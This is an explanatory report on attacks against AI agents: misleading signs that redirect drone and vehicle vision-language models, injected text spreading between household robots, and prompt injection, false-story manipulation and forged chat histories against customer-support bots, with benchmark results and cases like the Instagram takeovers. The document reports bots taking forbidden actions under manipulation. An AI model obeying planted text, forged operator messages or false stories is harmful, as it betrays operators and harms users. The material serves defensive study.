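With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost equally well on new images. InternVL2.5 often made the dangerous choice even without a sign. In the driving test, it did so 33.1% of the time without a sign and 51.3% of the time with one, so the sign explains only part of the 51.3%. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading. If they are right, a model that reads more accurately may be easier to mislead with a sign, unless it also gets better at deciding which signs to believe.

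Most of these tests used still images, but the researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but with the sign it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs, even though the lighting and the drone's height and angle kept changing.

### Signs on a real vehicle

Outside simulation, the researchers tested a small robotic car in a corridor where another robot blocked its way. They printed signs telling the car to continue and placed them either on the other robot or beside the route. GPT-4o gave the dangerous order to move forward 87.8% of the time with signs on the robot and 92.5% with signs beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively.

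The researchers scored the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, so the percentages are not collision rates. They do show that the signs still worked once printed, including in poor light and from different angles.

GPT-4o's explanations showed that it had recognised the danger. In one case it identified the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a crash, but still recommended doing so because the sign suggested that it was safe. A better object detector would not have corrected that decision, since the model had already identified the robot.

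### Orders and false facts

The text on the car's sign was an order, while the other two tests used false descriptions. In the landing test, a sign described a dangerous roof as safe. In the vehicle search, lettering identified an ordinary car as the police car the drone was looking for, and CloudTrack selected this decoy. That is the clearest example of a drone following something else because of what its camera saw.

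These claims need different defences. A model that never obeyed instructions on signs would ignore the sign in front of the car. It could still follow the decoy, because the lettering contained no instructions and the task required the model to use a vehicle's markings as evidence. False markings can fool people too, but the simulated attack worked even on cars that did not look like police cars, though their colour and shape were visible to the model.

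### Signs and patches that failed

The instruction on a sign is not always enough to make the agent obey. Two early signs told the driving agent to go ahead, but it correctly stopped for pedestrians. Changing only the colours made one of the signs work.

Wording mattered more than colour across the three tasks. With poorly chosen words, GPT-4o made the attacker's choice in 6.3% of landing tests and never in the vehicle search, even when the colours were optimised. The rates were 25.5% for landing and 86.5% for the vehicle search with well-chosen words in plain colours. Optimising both wording and colour raised them to 72.8% and 92.0%.

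The researchers also designed a separate sign for each landing image. These signs succeeded 84.4% of the time on the images they were made for, but only 48.4% on new ones. A specialised sign can therefore work better when the attacker knows exactly where the camera will be, but it is a poor choice if the drone's route may change.

They compared their signs with an older kind of attack, in which a meaningless patch of colour disrupts an image program. Against another vision-language model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the landing image succeeded only 10% of the time. Enlarging it to 64% of the image raised the rate to 40%, but a patch that size would cover most of the drone's view. This is consistent with the umbrella results, because the umbrella attacked a much simpler decision. It only had to make the tracker return a smaller box, while the patch had to change a model's choice after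 the model had described and compared two buildings.

### Why a drone cannot just ignore text

Burbano and colleagues propose several defences for vision-language models but do not test any. An operator could remove writing from the image before the model sees it, train the model not to obey signs, or adapt the mathematical guarantees developed for patches.

Removing writing from the camera's images would stop many of these attacks, but it would also hide stop signs and warnings. According to the conference slides, some legitimate signs move, so a drone can't rely on a map of approved ones. A road worker holding a temporary sign may be authorized to redirect traffic, but the camera usually can't check who that person is.

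Authentication works better in a closed setting. A warehouse could give its official signs a code that only the operator can produce, and its drones could ignore instructions on signs without one. The drones would also have to match each code to its correct location, because someone could move a genuine sign to a dangerous roof. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication fails on public streets and in disaster areas, where useful information may come from people the operator has never met. In their view, the agent must judge whether an instruction makes sense for its surroundings and task. GPT-4o's decision to drive towards an obstacle it had already recognised shows how difficult that can be.

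### How one robot's sign can affect another

Sharing one language model can help several robots divide up work, but it can also let one misleading message affect all of them. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this with simulated household robots in a kitchen. The robots had jobs such as putting food in the fridge, while the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

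The study covered 252 runs with GPT-4o-mini, usually five for each condition. Nagaraja and colleagues tested instructions added to the robots' task and instructions placed among the things a robot had supposedly seen. They inserted the second kind as text, as if a camera had read a notice perfectly. The success rates are therefore an upper limit for a real sign, which a robot might misread or never see. The system also had no filters to detect harmful instructions.

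With a single robot, a bare instruction among its observations achieved 20% of the attacker's goal on average, compared with 70% when the text presented the same actions as a response to a hazard. Attacks through observations were much less successful when the goal required four actions in the right order, averaging 15%, compared with 63% for the two breakages. Someone using a sign may therefore find it easier to trigger one harmful action than to direct a long series of them.

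The main result came from a test with two robots whose observations went to the model in a single request. When only the first robot's observations contained the misleading text, the second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. The first robot never did so when the text was only in the second robot's observations. With three robots, text given to the first affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while text given to the last affected neither of the other two.

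Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the robots in the request. They say the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the text in the second robot's observations. This is doubtful, because a language model receives the whole request before it starts its answer. The order could still affect how the model connects instructions with robots, but the experiment does not show exactly how. It also did not test misleading text given to the middle robot.

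In 13 of the 30 runs that tested the spread between robots, the robots also completed their legitimate task, so an operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack. When the first robot received the text, the second usually did more of the damage, so an investigator who looked only at the robot that broke the egg could easily miss where the instruction came from.

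### Separating the robots

Nagaraja and colleagues then sent the model a separate request for each robot, containing only that robot's observations. Text given to the first robot affected the second in none of five runs, compared with three of five when they retested the shared request. An earlier test of the shared request had produced five of five, which shows how much results can vary across so few runs. Separate requests also protected both other robots in a three-robot test.

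Separate requests did not protect a robot from misleading text in its own observations. When both robots received the text, the second acted on it in every run, with or without them.

The robots still shared a memory and a list of jobs. The researchers tried twelve new versions of the text to exploit this. The first eleven failed to make the second robot carry out a harmful action, even when that action was listed as its job. The twelfth presented the action as a way to protect the food the robot was supposed to move. This idea entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four, but the robot acted on it only once, after finishing its legitimate task.

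Ending a robot's session when its work is done would have prevented that one action. Separating the robots' memories, which the researchers did not test, might stop the misleading idea from spreading at all, but the robots would lose useful information about what the others had seen.

A group of drones that shares one model could have the same weakness. One drone could see a sign and another, perhaps on the far side of a building, could act on it. The kitchen tests make this plausible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen with cameras, moving aircraft and other models.

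### What this means for drones in service

The umbrella attack is the most directly relevant to drones already in use, because Xie and colleagues tested it on drones that anyone could buy. Their results apply to drones that judge distance by how large the tracked person appears on camera. The umbrella would not change the course of a drone that follows a fixed route and uses its camera only to record video.

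A sign can redirect a drone only if the drone uses a vision-language model and acts on its answer. Burbano and colleagues chose off-the-shelf models because several commercial flight controllers allow developers to connect them. This compatibility shows how such a drone could be built, but not that any particular delivery or police drone works this way. A model that describes the video to a human pilot might mislead the pilot, while one that chooses the landing site can send the drone there directly. Operators therefore need to know which decisions the model can make, as well as whether the drone has one.

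The models in these tests are also no longer current. Newer models may be better at rejecting suspicious signs, or they may be more likely to follow signs because they read text better. The results for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 can't show which effect is stronger.

Separate sensors would catch some of these attacks but not others:

| Attack | What an obstacle sensor could catch | What a position sensor could catch |
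|---|---|---|
| Umbrella that draws the drone closer | An imminent collision, if the sensor covers that direction | Unexpected movement, but not the distance to the person unless the drone also knows where they are |
| Sign that calls a dangerous roof safe | People or debris, once the drone is close enough | A roof outside the approved landing area |
| Sign that tells a vehicle to drive on | The object ahead | Little, if the vehicle stays on its planned route |
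| False markings on a decoy car | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual, unless the real car reports where it is |

An obstacle sensor helps only if it can override the vision-language model's decision. If the sensor's warning is just another input, the model may disregard it, as GPT-4o disregarded the obstacle it had detected. An automatic brake that the model cannot switch off would avoid this problem.

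Even a reliable brake might not protect a drone from the umbrella attack. Stopping 3 metres from a person prevents a collision but leaves the drone well within range of a net gun. To avoid capture, the drone would need to keep a larger minimum distance, which would make it less useful for close filming. The decoy car is even harder to defend against, because the drone is supposed to follow a car at a safe distance. Its sensors could all indicate a safe flight while it followed the wrong car.

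## Why can a customer's message override a support bot's instructions?

A customer's message can override a support bot's instructions because the language model receives both in one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, which makes a model more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What the model receives

Suppose an online shop refunds lamps within 30 days of delivery, and a customer whose lamp arrived 45 days ago opens the chat to ask for a refund. Before the model writes a reply, the shop's software assembles an input like this:

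| Part of the input | Who wrote it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Help customers politely and follow the refund policy |
| Refund policy | The shop | Refunds within 30 days of delivery |
| Earlier turns | The customer and the bot | A greeting and an order number |
| Order record, fetched by a tool | The shop's database | Lamp delivered 45 days ago |
| Retrieved document | The lamp's maker | How to check a faulty switch |
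| Newest message | The customer | A request for a refund |

The software joins the parts end to end and breaks the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds special tokens to mark where each part starts and whether it comes from the operator, the customer or a tool. Deng, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) that these markers structure the conversation but do not isolate one part from another. The model processes them as tokens, along with everything else. It uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. When the model issues a refund, it produces tokens in a format that the shop's software recognises as a tool request.

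In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with an older weakness in websites. Careless websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a command written in SQL, the language used to give databases commands, and the database would run any command hidden in that text. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database could never run the text. The same fix can't be applied to current language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate place for commands.

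### Why training gives no guarantee

Developers teach a model whose instructions take priority by showing it many conversations in which instructions conflict. They adjust the model's internal numbers to make replies that follow the operator's instructions more likely. After enough training, the model will usually refuse a refund on day 45, however firmly the customer demands one.

The model has learned a pattern from examples. It doesn't check who wrote each sentence and discard those from people without authority. A message unlike the training examples may therefore get a different response, and no set of examples can cover every way of phrasing a message.

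The pattern is also hard to learn because the shop wants its bot to follow many of the customer's instructions. A customer may ask it to reply in Spanish or send a replacement to a different address. The model can't ignore all instructions from customers, so it has to judge which ones they have the right to give.

A short program that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit gives the same answer whatever the customer writes. A model that gets the answer right 999 times in 1,000 would be almost as good if its mistakes were random, but an attacker who finds wording that causes a mistake can reuse it until someone notices.

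### Three ways to get an undeserved refund

A customer can try to override the shop's 30-day rule by writing a message that leads the model to treat the rule as cancelled, or to treat the customer as someone who can cancel it.

A customer can also get a refund by lying, without overriding the bot's policy. Suppose the shop also refunds lamps that arrive broken, with no time limit. The customer claims the lamp was broken, and the bot refunds it, as the policy requires for a broken lamp. The shop's database holds the delivery date but not the condition of the lamp, so the bot has to take the customer's word or ask for evidence. This is the same fraud that people try on human staff. Strictly speaking, it isn't prompt injection, because the model follows no instruction from the attacker, and a model that ranked its instructions perfectly could still fall for it.

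An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a support ticket, an attached receipt or a product review. If the shop uses another bot to summarise tickets for its staff, a customer's ticket may reach a model that can do more than the one in the chat window. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for this kind of attack, in which the text comes from a third party.

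### The one-dollar Chevrolet and the swearing parcel bot

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried out the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership that used OpenAI's technology for the bot. Bakke got it to agree with whatever he said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which sold for more than $50,000, and the bot accepted. His screenshots spread widely, and other visitors got the bot to write computer code. The dealership did not lose a car, and the bot soon disappeared from its site.

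The deal was almost certainly not binding, although many people repeated the story as if the dealership had really sold the car. No court ruled on it, because Bakke did not try to enforce it. The low price alone would not settle the matter, since courts don't usually ask whether a price is fair. How a reasonable buyer would have understood the offer matters more. Bakke had supplied the "legally binding" wording himself and had no reason to think the dealership meant to sell him a Tahoe for a dollar.

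California's Supreme Court had already dealt with a much more believable mistake in *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001). A newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $12,000 less than intended. The court found that the customer who accepted the price had a contract, but it let the dealer cancel because the mistake was honest. A buyer who caused the mistake on purpose would have a weaker case.

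In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. The bot couldn't find it or give him a phone number, so he asked for a poem about a useless chatbot, then got the bot to swear and call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the part of the chat that used AI. The company suffered only embarrassment, so this was closer to jailbreaking than to hijacking.

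Air Canada had to pay a customer because its bot gave him wrong information, but nobody had attacked the bot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the bot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline initially refused to pay.

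In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had asked an honest question and reasonably relied on the answer, whereas Bakke knew the answer he got was a joke. A company may be liable for its bot's mistakes under this ruling, but the ruling doesn't support someone who causes a mistake and then tries to profit from it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

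### Free computation from company bots

The visitors who got the Chevrolet bot to write code were using a model that somebody else paid for. This is a mild form of hijacking, and visitors can often do it without overriding any instructions, because a general-purpose model will answer unrelated questions unless something stops it.

Reporters for CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) got Amazon's customer-service bot to do unrelated work, like that in social media posts where visitors had obtained a short program and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Screenshots are poor evidence of such behavior, however. Another popular example appeared to show the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot writing code, but Chipotle told the reporters that someone had faked the image and that its bot did not use generative AI.

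The possible cost is easier to estimate than the number of people doing this. Nik Kale, a member of an industry group on AI security, told CIO.com that an ordinary question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations cost ten times as much as the others, they make up about 34% of the total bill:

(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

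But the 5% is hypothetical. None of the analysts in the report had measured how much traffic comes from freeloaders, and they disagreed about whether it matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Nader Henein of Gartner doubted that the cost would be serious, because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models.

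Companies can limit the length of answers, but people can split a long task into short ones, and the limit may cut off customers with complicated problems. A commentary published the next day, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that it may be best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers. That is reasonable advice for a bot that can only talk. But if the bot can also pay refunds, the fact that strangers can get it to write code is a reason to check what else they can get it to do.

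### Tests on bots with a written policy

IBM researchers Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker that uses false stories. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, they tested it on simulated airline and retail bots whose written policies forbade the actions it requested. One part of the attacker studied the policy, another planned a story and listed facts to avoid mentioning, and a third held the conversation. For example, the attacker might claim to have bought insurance to get a ticket cancelled when the airline's rules did not allow it. A test counted as successful only if the bot carried out the forbidden action.

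The airline tests covered 20 tasks, with four separate attempts at each. The bot and the attacker both used GPT-4o.

| Approach | Success in one attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Planned false story | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct attempt to override the instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Asking without a planned strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |

The false stories worked much better than the override. The last row may be more worrying for an airline, because a simulated customer with no planned strategy got the forbidden action more than 40% of the time.

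The retail bot was much harder to fool. It had to verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, and GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of single attempts and in 6.7% of tasks over four attempts. A bot using Qwen2.5 broke it in 46.7% of tasks over four attempts. GPT-4o probably did better partly because the bot had a tool for checking identity and so did not have to rely on the customer's word.

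These models are old now, and the attacker could read the company's policy, which is an unusual advantage. Without the part that analysed the policy, the attacker's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 70% to 55%.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage and tested newer models. Its simulated shop bot had 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbade each thing the attacker wanted, such as sending a refund as a gift card to a new email address without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol played the attacker and could not see the policy or the tools. It had a persona, a prepared story and a set of tactics, and it adapted them to the bot's replies within a single conversation.

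The researchers compared this with a simpler attacker that had the same goal but no prepared tactics. In another test, the customer first made a genuine, unrelated request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and started the attack after the bot had handled it. The table shows the share of tests that each model failed.

| Model behind the bot | No prepared tactics | Story and tactics | Story and tactics after a genuine request |
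|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

A bot could fail here even if it resisted the attack. Once the attacker ran out of tactics, they often asked for something the policy allowed, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, and a bot that refused this request also failed. The 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore not the share of attacks that ended in an unauthorised action, and it can't be compared directly with the IBM results. The test with prepared stories also has less variety than its 153 attacks suggest, because the researchers made them from 17 scenarios by changing names, orders and other details.

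Comparing results across each row is more informative because the model and the definition of failure stay the same. Every model did worse against a prepared story, and worse still when the attack followed a genuine request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the second effect to trust that the bot builds up during the genuine request. For two of the models, they checked that longer conversations alone did not explain it. "Trust" may not be the right word for what changes inside a model, but the practical risk is still that an attacker can begin by behaving like an ordinary customer.

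### What happens when thousands of people try

Public competitions let people invent their own attack strategies, whereas simulated attackers follow the ones researchers give them. Some participants need little expertise. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* records a study by the security company Immersive Labs in which 88% of participants got a bot to reveal sensitive information. The OECD classed this as a hazard because nobody had been harmed.

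*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they had to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a customer listed as 14 years old in the operator's instructions. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model.

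Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while planted instructions succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A company that has tested its bot only by typing into the chat window may have missed the bot's greater weakness. When the organisers later reused some of the best attacks on 19 models, most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

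*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for the later contest that NIST also reported on, which tested only planted instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 27.1% from 2025 because the rules had changed. In most scenarios, an attack now counted only if the bot also left it out of its final reply, so that the user would not notice. The organisers also divided successes by all attempts, including many that participants never submitted for judging.

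In other ways the later contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the bot, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The contest did not test attackers who adapt to the bot's replies over several turns, as a customer in a chat can.

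### Better prompts, training, filters and judges

Developers have tried to protect the model by marking in the prompt which text to trust, or by training the model on examples of attacks. They can also add a filter, usually a smaller model, to detect suspicious input or output, or use a second language model to review the first one's proposed actions.

Many of these defences appear highly effective when researchers test them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against attackers who could revise an attack after seeing how it failed. Some attackers were programs that generated and improved messages, and others were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

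Two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of the known attacks, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against one model trained to resist planted instructions, their success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed against more than 90% of these attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. A successful message can look like an ordinary business note, so a filter strict enough to stop it also blocks honest customers.

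The automated attackers had a lot of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see how confident each filter was that a message was hostile. A customer at a chat window has neither advantage. But in a direct comparison, the people in the competition succeeded in every scenario and the automated search in 69%, even though the people had less information. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

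A judge can review the policy and the whole conversation before the bot acts. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested one that could block any change to the shop's records, and it reduced the average failure rate from 39% to 30%. The judge reads the same false story as the bot, so it can detect a skipped step but not a lie about something only the customer knows. The judge also made two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly worse on a score that combines refusing attacks with completing legitimate requests.

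Reminding the bot of its policy is easier, but the results are mixed. Nakash and colleagues found that repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked better than telling the model that the policy outranked the customer. Even so, the attacker succeeded at more than 80% of the airline tasks with four attempts at each. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues repeated the full policy just before an attack, the failure rate for the two models they tried it on barely changed, from 50.4% without the reminder to 51.3% with it.

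### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, but he argues that no comparable fix exists inside a language model.

He advises companies to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop them. He also recommends logging failed tool requests, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests it may not have a good use for a language model.

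OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which announced stronger protection for the agent in its web browser. The company compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI was still optimistic about reducing the risk over time. Its update included a model trained to resist a new class of attacks that the company's own automated testing had found.

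The two organisations gave different reasons. David C's argument depends on how current models process text, so a new kind of model that kept instructions separate could weaken it. OpenAI's comparison with scams would still apply to such a model, because people can fall for scams even when they know whose orders to follow.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through deception) more than simple attempts to override a prompt. OpenAI was describing instructions planted in outside content, but the IBM airline tests found the same pattern in direct conversation, where false stories succeeded 70% of the time and overrides 47.5%. Keeping instructions separate from other text would help against overrides, but it would not help the lamp shop's bot determine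 whether the lamp had really arrived broken.

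## How do flaws in the software around a support bot give strangers control?

The software around a support bot gives strangers control when it trusts something they can supply or alter, such as an email address, the record of a conversation or the text of the bot's reply. Some attacks also require misleading the language model, but others would work even if the model followed every rule.

### The Instagram takeovers

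In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, strangers had used it to take over several well-known Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have seized short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

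The hackers showed their method in a video on Telegram. They made their connection appear to come from the account owner's area, started a password reset and asked the support bot to link the account to their own email address. The bot sent that address a code that let them set a new password. Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie video. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a security blog's claim that attackers passed this check with AI videos made from the owner's public photos.

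Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, in a filing published in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so strangers may have been using the flaw for more than six weeks. Meta discovered the breach the day instructions began to spread on Telegram.

The true number may be lower, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider. The headline of Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) therefore presents the maximum possible number as the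 actual number. The accounts contained private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, but Meta did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An attacker who had a new password but not the phone could not get in. Meta and the hackers agree on this, and the hackers said their method failed on every account that had two-factor authentication turned on. The protection worked because the bot evidently could not waive the second check.

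Meta switched off the tool on 31 May and cancelled the reset links that attackers might still use. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. On 1 June its spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had already fixed the issue. On 2 June, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. "Fixed" looks like an overstatement, because in its letter of 5 June Meta was still promising to repair the faulty check before turning the tool back on.

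### Was the bot tricked?

Meta wrote that its support bot "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a "separate code path". Because of the bug, the system did not check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account. Most press reports instead described the bot as easily fooled. Krebs on Security wrote that the instructions showed how to "trick" it, and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who thinks bots are as open to persuasion as human support staff.

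Both explanations can describe the same conversation. A person asks for a reset, the model passes the request to other software, and that software should refuse if the address is wrong. Meta's version fits the evidence well, though the company had an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its new AI product. The hackers reportedly just pretended to own the account and asked, without an elaborate story or any attempt to cancel the bot's instructions. This is to be expected if no software behind the bot checked the address, but the same thing might have happened if Meta had trusted the model to judge ownership itself.

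Commentators also disagreed about what to call the attack. The Decoder described it as a prompt injection at its core. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined that term, thought the case hardly qualified, because prompt injection has to work against the operator's wishes and Meta wanted its assistant to help people who asked for a reset. The term fits if the attackers got the model to break a rule in its system prompt against unfamiliar addresses, but not if Meta had left that check to other software and the model worked as intended. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the system prompt.

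Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* uses the term "confused deputy", which fits whichever explanation is right. A system with the power to change other people's accounts used that power for someone who had no right to them. The case differs from Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file for a legitimate customer who lacked permission to touch it. Instagram's recovery system never established who was making the request, so authentication failed before authorisation came up.

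The right repair depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If attackers had talked the model into breaking a rule, Meta could train it better, give it stricter instructions or add a filter, but these measures would only make such failures rarer. If the system lacked a check, a few lines of ordinary code can reject every address that is not on the account, whatever anyone types to the bot. Meta promised the second kind of repair and said it was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

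That repair may not be enough if the hackers' video is accurate. Meta described a reset link sent to an address that wasn't on the account, and comparing the addresses stops that attack. But the video showed the bot adding a new address to the account. An attacker who gets their own address added first will pass the comparison, so the software also has to control who can add an address.

A strict check also shuts out some of the people the tool is meant to help, because an owner who has lost both the password and the email account has nowhere to receive a link. These owners need another way to prove who they are, but if the reports about selfie videos are true, Meta's existing alternative was not safe either.

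### Who keeps the record of the conversation?

The software has to give the language model the earlier turns of a chat before every reply. It can store them on the company's server, or leave them in the visitor's browser and have the browser send back the whole conversation with each new message. But visitors control the browser and can change what it sends.

Suppose the lamp shop's bot has refused a refund on day 45. A dishonest customer could send back a chat history in which the bot had already agreed to make an exception. The model would have no other record to compare it with. The customer could also add a message labelled as coming from the shop. Because the model is trained to give priority to the shop's messages, it would be more likely to obey the fake one.

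In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues looked for this weakness in 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made website add-ons used mostly by small organisations. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024, including the sites of local governments, universities and international airports. They checked 200 of these sites by hand, and 125 had a working bot.

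Eight of the plugins, which together served about 8,000 sites, accepted the visitor's version of the conversation without checking it. Seven also accepted messages forged to look like the operator's. None of them showed the forgery in the logs that the site's owner could see.

Kaya and colleagues then tried to obtain the system prompt from 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They worked only within their own chats and gave site owners a way to opt out. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites, forging an operator message on 56%, and forging a message from the bot on 55%. Together, the attempts exposed prompts on 219 sites. Most of these prompts were hardly secret, since 76% were close copies of standard templates. The result matters more as evidence that forged messages can get a bot to do what it would otherwise refuse.

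### What forgery adds

To measure the effect under controlled conditions, the researchers built a sales bot for a water-bottle company and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten times for each combination of settings. In one test, the attacker wanted the bot to write computer code. In the other, the attacker wanted it to send the whole company a link the attacker had chosen, using a tool meant for alerting staff when a customer mentioned certain topics. The table gives the attacks' average success rates across the 11 models.

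| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Ordinary message | Forged message from the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get free code | Sets no firm limits | 10% | 59% |
| Get free code | Limits the bot to its job | 0% | 38% |
| Get free code | Also forbids coding by name | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Sets no firm limits | 37% | 48% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Limits the bot to its job | 38% | 67% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Also forbids coding by name | 37% | 71% |

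A firm system prompt stopped ordinary messages from getting code, but forged messages partly undid that protection. Messages forged to look like the operator's usually got code more often than those forged to look like the bot's. The researchers could test forged operator messages only on the five OpenAI models. Under the loosest prompt, these messages got code 98% of the time, compared with 52% for forged bot messages and 0% for ordinary ones.

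Firm prompts did nothing to protect the alert tool. Kaya and colleagues conclude that limiting what a bot talks about and limiting how it uses a tool are largely separate problems. The averages also combine very different results. Ordinary messages got the three Gemini models to misuse the tool every time, but almost never worked on the OpenAI models. All 11 models are at least a year old, so the gap between forged and ordinary messages is more informative than the exact rates.

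The tool results matter because website owners were quick to connect their bots to other systems. Within about three months after the most popular plugin began offering tools, 144 of its bots had them, and 42 of those used functions the site owners had added themselves. The researchers did not test these functions because they feared changing something on a live site. The available descriptions suggested that some could look up orders or help recover passwords, powers similar to those of Instagram's assistant.

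### Reviews that carry the shop's authority

A plugin can lead the model to treat a stranger's words as the company's, even when the stranger forges nothing. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the site into the bot's reference material, and they did not separate the shop's product descriptions from its customers' reviews. Seven of the plugins labelled copied text as the operator's own instructions when they passed it to the model. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops and found that 13 had bots that could repeat details from reviews.

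In a simulation, the researchers planted a review meant to make the bot promote a rival brand of water bottle. Under the loosest system prompt, the attack worked in about 40% of trials when the software added the review to the operator's instructions. It worked in about 13% when the software labelled the review as the output of a tool, which models are trained to give the least weight. The model and the review were the same, so the difference came from how the plugin's programmers chose to pass the review to the model.

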